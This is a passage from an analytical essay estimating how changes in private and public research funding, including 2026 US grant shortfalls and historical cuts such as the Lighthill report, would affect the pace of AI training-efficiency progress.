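The shortage probably influenced what DeepSeek worked on, since a company with faster connections would have had less reason to write that code. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said its problem was access to advanced chips, not money. The $5.6 million also excludes the cost of all earlier research and experiments, according to DeepSeek's technical report. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had invested more than $500 million in chips, so its compute was scarce only compared with that of the largest American companies.

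Other companies had paid for much of the research behind DeepSeek-V3. The model uses the Transformer and sparse mixture of experts from Google, fill-in-the-middle training from OpenAI, and multi-token prediction from Meta. By Barnett's count, the experiments for multi-token prediction alone took about 12% as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's main training stage. DeepSeek developed and published important methods of its own, but it could also choose from ideas that others had already tested.

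Nor does DeepSeek's efficiency stand out in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, though that is weak evidence about scarcity in either direction.

DeepSeek shows how well one company can do with limited compute while others spend freely. If investment fell everywhere, each developer would have fewer new methods to borrow and fewer strong models to learn from. With fewer resources, researchers would drop wasteful experiments and look for methods that work at smaller scale, which could offset some of the loss. This is similar to a value of *a* below 1 in the production equation, where the last half of the research input contributes less than the first.

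### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused training in 2026 for safety reasons, which might look like a natural test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release and held back its largest planned run until August 28. It announced a broader pause in September. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments.

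We can learn little from these pauses about the effects of losing funding. Both companies kept paying their staff and suppliers, and people who couldn't train one model could analyse results or work on another. When OpenAI cut the chips for reinforcement learning on its Astra models in August, its researchers used most of the equivalent capacity elsewhere. Even if all research had stopped for a month, a company improving 3x per year would have been only about 9% less efficient than otherwise, a difference too small for any existing method to detect.

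### A worked range for a halving

The effect of a large cut depends on how long it lasts. The following calculation assumes that private research spending halves, and starts on the day that spending falls. With today's reserves and contracts, that could be a year or more after investors pull back. It makes these assumptions:

- Every leading developer halves its research spending at once, and public funding doesn't replace any of it. This is pessimistic, because Google and Meta could probably avoid such a cut.
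- Staff, data, experiment compute and training compute all fall in the same proportion.
- Until then, research input, training compute and efficiency were each growing 3x per year.
- While budgets are flat, cheaper hardware lets them buy 1.3 times as much research each year. This is optimistic for salaries.
- AI systems don't replace the lost research.

The table shows the efficiency gain over three years, which would be 27x without the cut. The first column assumes that researchers often duplicate each other's work (a = b = 0.5), so losing some of them slows progress less. The second and third assume no duplication (a = b = 1), and the third also attributes half of past progress to larger training runs.

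| After spending halves | With duplication | Without duplication | Half of progress from larger runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| It immediately resumes its old growth | 16x | 14x | 14x |
| It stays flat for one year, then resumes its old growth | 9x | 7x | 6x |
| It stays flat for three years | 6x | 3.5x | 2x |

For example, the 3.5x is 1 + 1.10 × 0.5 × 4.56, where 1.10 is the initial growth rate of efficiency and 0.5 is the cut. Because hardware gets cheaper, the flat budget buys 4.56 years' worth of research at the reduced level in three years, which gives the last factor.

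The range of 2x to 16x works out to an average of 1.3x to 2.5x per year instead of 3x. How quickly spending recovers matters more than which version of the equation is right. If efficiency had been growing 10x per year, the three figures in the middle column would be about 250x, 56x and 14x, compared with 1,000x without the cut.

The assumption about AI systems could be wrong in either direction. Better AI might replace some of the lost staff, but it would need chips that developers could no longer afford.

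These figures understate how far leading models would fall behind, because the models' training runs would also be smaller. Effective compute would grow 729-fold in three years without the cut, but only twofold to sixfold if spending halved and stayed flat.

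## What changes in public research funding would do

Congress has rejected most of President Trump's proposed cuts to public research, but American agencies are still making far fewer new grants than they used to. Approved budgets are therefore a poor guide to the amount of research that universities can do.

### What governments are doing

The table compares requests with decisions for the NSF and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NSF budgets come from the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). The information on the 2027 bills comes from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, a November 19 article by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. The NIH figures come from WXXI News' *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026) and Harvard University's *President Trump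 Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026).

| Agency and fiscal year | Requested change | Congress's response by November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, 2026 | −57% | Approved $8.75 billion, 3% less than in 2025 |
| NSF, 2027 | −55% | House bill: −20%. Senate bill: +1%. Neither is law |
| NIH, 2026 | −41% | Approved about as much as in previous years |
| NIH, 2027 | −13% | No final decision |

The administration's budget requests would cut AI funding less than funding for the rest of science. For 2026, it proposed to keep AI funding level while cutting the NSF's total budget by more than half, according to Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025). For 2027, it requested $655 million for AI at the NSF, less than in 2025. But *Guest Post from Peter Brass, Former NSF Theory Director* (2026) reports that the same request would cut the NSF's computing directorate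 from $0.9 billion to $0.3 billion. If both figures are right, more than half of the AI money would have to go through other directorates, presumably mostly to scientists who apply AI in their own fields.

Under that request, the NSF expects to fund 7% of proposals instead of 18%. The Ecological Society of America (2026) reports that the number of people the agency supports, including students and teachers, would fall from over 305,000 to about 94,000.

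Congress has not approved those cuts, but new grants have become scarce. The NSF was on course to make about 6,100 new grants in fiscal 2026, 46% below the 2021–2024 average, according to a Chinese summary of reporting by *Nature* (文, 2026, *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少*). One reason is that the agency set aside $1 billion, mostly for a programme in fields such as AI and advanced materials. Another is that it now usually pays for a grant in full at the start instead of year by year. Paying upfront reduces the number of new grants now but leaves more money for them later, so the amount of research has not fallen by 46%.

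The NIH spent its whole budget in both 2025 and 2026, but it too made fewer awards, and some universities responded by admitting fewer graduate students, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026).

The NSF also began terminating existing grants in April 2025. Some of them were for AI topics such as detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (2026). Brass estimates that the cancellations affected only about 2% of awards outside education and social science, and that the agency restored perhaps a third of those. The shortage of new grants probably matters more for AI than the cancellations do.

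The NSF is expanding researchers' access to computing. Its National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) offers them chips, data and models, some of which come from companies. The NAIRR pilot has supported over 800 projects since January 2024, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. Bruch (2026) reports that in September 2026 the NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre. That is only $7 million a year, mainly for coordination, training and support. The NSF has also announced a $100 million programme for up to ten regional computing hubs, but it expects its partners to supply most of the computing.

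Ellen Zegura, who leads the NSF's computing directorate, expects the agency to be "priced out" of the most powerful computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. She wants researchers to have access to the next level down, where they can still show that an idea might work at large scale. This seems a sensible target. Repeating the Chinchilla experiments would cost about $230,000, by the earlier estimate, and a few public grants could pay for work of that size.

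Other governments have mostly promised increases:

- In July 2025, the European Commission proposed €175 billion for its main research programme in 2028–2034, up from about €95 billion in the previous seven years. The proposal needed the approval of member states and the European Parliament.
- In January 2025, the British government set a target of expanding public AI research computing at least 20-fold by 2030.
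- Canada's 2024 budget included C$2 billion over five years for AI computing, partly to encourage private data centres.
- China's central government budgeted about 398 billion yuan ($55 billion) for science and technology in 2025, a 10% increase.

The European and Chinese totals cover all of science, and none of these governments has said how much will go towards more efficient training.

### What public research has done in other fields

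Governments, like investors, tend to fund fields that already look promising, so economists who study public research also look for funding changes that had some other cause.

In *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth*, Dyèvre (2023) followed listed American companies from 1950 to 2020 and measured how closely each company's technologies overlapped with those of each federal agency. Wars, the space race and the 1973 oil crisis changed the agencies' budgets for reasons unrelated to any one company, so he could compare companies that were more exposed to the changes with those that were less exposed. A 1% fall in exposure to public research lowered a company's productivity by about 0.17%.

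Dyèvre also compared public with private research. The American patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners are more lenient than others. Using this variation, he found that spillovers from public research raised productivity three times as much as those from private research.

These results may not carry over to AI, because they come from large listed companies and rely on patents, which are a poor measure of AI progress. The 0.17% estimate could also imply either a trivial delay or a very long one, depending on whether AI would lose a similar percentage of efficiency or a similar number of years of progress, which can't be determined from data on listed companies. If the estimate held for large cuts, halving public research would lower productivity by about 11%, or about eight years of growth in an economy where productivity grows 1.4% per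 year. If AI efficiency also fell by 11% but kept growing 3x per year, developers would make up the loss in about six weeks.

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied the whole American economy, using changes in the research budgets that Congress approved. According to Dyèvre, they found that 1% more government research raised productivity by about 0.2%, close to his own estimate. The agreement is encouraging because the methods differ. But the gains appeared only in the long run, and methods of training AI change so quickly that delays in the postwar economy may not be a good predictor of delays in AI.

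Azoulay and colleagues (2019) studied health research, where quirks in the NIH's funding rules gave some areas more money than others with similar applications. According to Dyèvre's summary, an extra $10 million led to 1.4 additional patents in the medical area that received the money and 2.2 in other areas. Patents are much more important for drugs than for training methods, so these figures are weak evidence about AI. But the benefit to other areas is relevant, because federal support for psychologists' research on neural networks later helped AI, and a count of grants labelled "AI" would have missed that support.

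*The Public Origins of American Innovation* (Gazzani, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) finds that patents funded by the government but owned by others, such as universities or companies, made up about 2% of all patents but accounted for about 20% of medium-term fluctuations in productivity. The link was strongest for research funded by the NIH and NSF. Universities and research institutes did better than companies at turning public money into productivity gains.

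The 20% refers to ups and downs around the trend, so it does not mean that public funding caused 20% of productivity growth. It could also partly reflect officials' skill at choosing fields that were about to take off. The figure covers decades when the government was a major funder of most new technology, whereas companies now pay for most research on frontier AI.

### Two cuts and a small programme

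Public funding for AI has been cut before. In 1973, Britain's Science Research Council published a report by the mathematician James Lighthill, who argued that AI had failed to deliver on its promises. He pointed out that methods that worked on toy problems failed on realistic ones, because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. The council cut its support, and AI research survived at only a few British universities. Large-scale funding did not return until the Alvey programme began in 1983.

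It is much harder to find an effect on the field worldwide. Geoffrey Hinton was a doctoral student in Edinburgh when the report came out. He finished his degree, had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to California, where he began the work with David Rumelhart that led to the 1986 backpropagation paper. Britain lost a researcher, but his move may have done very little harm to neural network research. Lighthill was also partly right about the methods of the time, so progress would probably have been slow even with more money.

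DARPA, the American military's research agency, became less willing to fund open-ended work in the same period, after Congress told the Defense Department in 1969 to pay only for research with a direct military purpose. In 1976 it ended a five-year, $15 million programme on speech understanding, although a system from Carnegie Mellon University could by then recognise about 1,000 words. IBM kept working on speech recognition and helped establish the statistical methods that later dominated the field. DARPA resumed funding speech research in the 1980s.

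In this case a company filled much of the gap, perhaps because a machine that takes dictation has obvious commercial value. Neural networks had no obvious commercial use in the 1970s, and most companies ignored them.

The best-known example of long-term research funding is in Canada. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which gets money from governments and private donors, helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987. In 2004, when neural networks were out of fashion, it started a programme on them led by Hinton. The programme reportedly cost only hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, and its members included Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun. Hinton's group produced AlexNet in 2012, and Bengio's group published its work on attention in 2014.

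CIFAR mainly paid for meetings and researchers' time, which helped a scattered group keep working on neural networks when the idea was unpopular. But another group, in Switzerland, trained neural networks on graphics chips and won image-recognition contests in 2011, a year before AlexNet, so deep learning would probably have arrived within a few years without CIFAR. The case is also famous because it worked. Nobody has compiled a list of small, steady programmes that failed, so their success rate is unknown.

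Even so, bringing deep learning forward by a year or two for a few million dollars would be a very high return. The three cases suggest that stable support for a few researchers can matter more than the size of a national budget, if someone picks the right researchers.

### Effects next year and in twenty years

A cut in public funding would hardly affect next year's training efficiency. A generous estimate is that governments pay for 5% of the research that makes training more efficient. If all of that research stopped at once, efficiency would grow 2.9x over the next year instead of 3x, assuming a = b = 1 in the production equation. If private research continued to triple every year, it would replace the missing input in 17 days.

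This calculation treats every dollar of research as equally useful for the next model, but universities do much of their work for other purposes, such as training people. The Computing Research Association's *NSF Budget Cuts Would Put the Future of U.S. Innovation and Security* says the NSF funds nearly 80% of fundamental computing research at American institutions. This is probably a share of federal funding rather than of all funding, but either way few other agencies could replace it.

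An American doctorate takes five or six years, so if universities admit fewer doctoral students in 2027, the shortage of graduates will begin in about 2032. Universities, start-ups and smaller laboratories would have trouble hiring before the leading developers did, because the leading developers pay the most and can also hire from abroad or from fields such as physics. Frontier progress could still slow if the students turned away included one of the few people who contribute to several major innovations, but nobody can identify those people when they apply.

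Over several years, a funding cut would also reduce the number of new methods published openly. FlashAttention and direct preference optimization came from university groups, and any developer could use them. Without such papers, large companies would probably find similar methods, but they might keep them secret. A cut could therefore slow the spread of good methods more than it slows progress at the frontier, and widen the gap between the leading developers and everyone else.

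New paradigms take the longest to produce results. Twenty-six years passed between the backpropagation paper and AlexNet, and another five before the Transformer. If funders had abandoned neural networks in 1990, hardly anyone would have noticed the loss for two decades. Over that timescale, a small public programme could in principle matter more than all the incremental improvements companies make, though we could not know this in advance.

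The importance of these delayed effects depends partly on how soon AI can do AI research. A shortage of new graduates will matter much less if AI systems do most of that research by the mid-2030s. If AI systems still only assist human researchers by then, the shortage will arrive when the easier gains from larger training runs may be running out.

### Would companies fill the gap?

There is a strong case that companies would replace lost public funding for research close to a product. They already spend far more than governments on this research, and they earn money directly from cheaper training. They have built most of their recent methods on other companies' work. If a university group stopped working on faster attention, several developers would have the staff and the motive to continue the work. Other governments could replace some of the remaining funding, as American funders did for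 Hinton after Britain cut research funding.

Companies might not make up for cuts in public research funding, because much of the benefit would go to others. A company has little reason to pay for an idea that its competitors will use just as much, or for a doctoral student whom a competitor may hire. Dyèvre found that patents from public research were more than twice as likely as private ones to build on scientific papers, and more likely to open up new technical fields. Small companies cited them disproportionately.

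A cut in public research funding may also reduce private research spending. Dyèvre cites work by Moretti and colleagues, who found that companies receiving government research money spent more of their own money on research. This effect is unlikely to be large at OpenAI or Anthropic, whose budgets depend on investors and customers, but it could matter for smaller companies.

If public funding were cut, companies would probably replace work that pays off within a few years, but not much open research with no clear use. The historical cases fit this reasonably well, since IBM continued with speech recognition while neural networks depended on a few academics and laboratories such as Bell Labs. But there are only a handful of cases, and today's AI companies can afford more speculative research than IBM could in 1976, an advantage they would lose if private investment fell.

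### More money, but for what?

An increase in public funding would not necessarily speed up frontier progress either. Much of the new American money, including the $5 billion pledge, is for applying AI in other sciences. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reports that the White House will draw this money from the budgets of the NSF, NASA and other agencies, while total research funding is set to fall. The pledge could therefore reduce basic computing research if agencies divert money from it.

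The NSF's AI institutes have a similar emphasis. The agency recently announced $100 million for a coordinating hub and five institutes, whose topics include materials discovery, education and how people work with AI. A better material might eventually lead to better chips and make training cheaper, but that would be hardware rather than algorithmic progress.

Governments also fund safety work. NIST, for example, has requested a budget increase for its AI centre to pay for more tests of American and foreign models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses. Such tests can reveal problems in a model without making the next one cheaper to train. Interpretability research, the effort to explain what happens inside a neural network, has mostly had little effect on training efficiency so far.

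Safety research cannot always be separated from research that makes models more capable. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed learning from human preferences in 2017 partly because they wanted AI systems to pursue goals that people find hard to specify. The method later became a standard way to improve language models. If interpretability researchers learned why some training examples teach a model more than others, developers could also use that knowledge to improve models.
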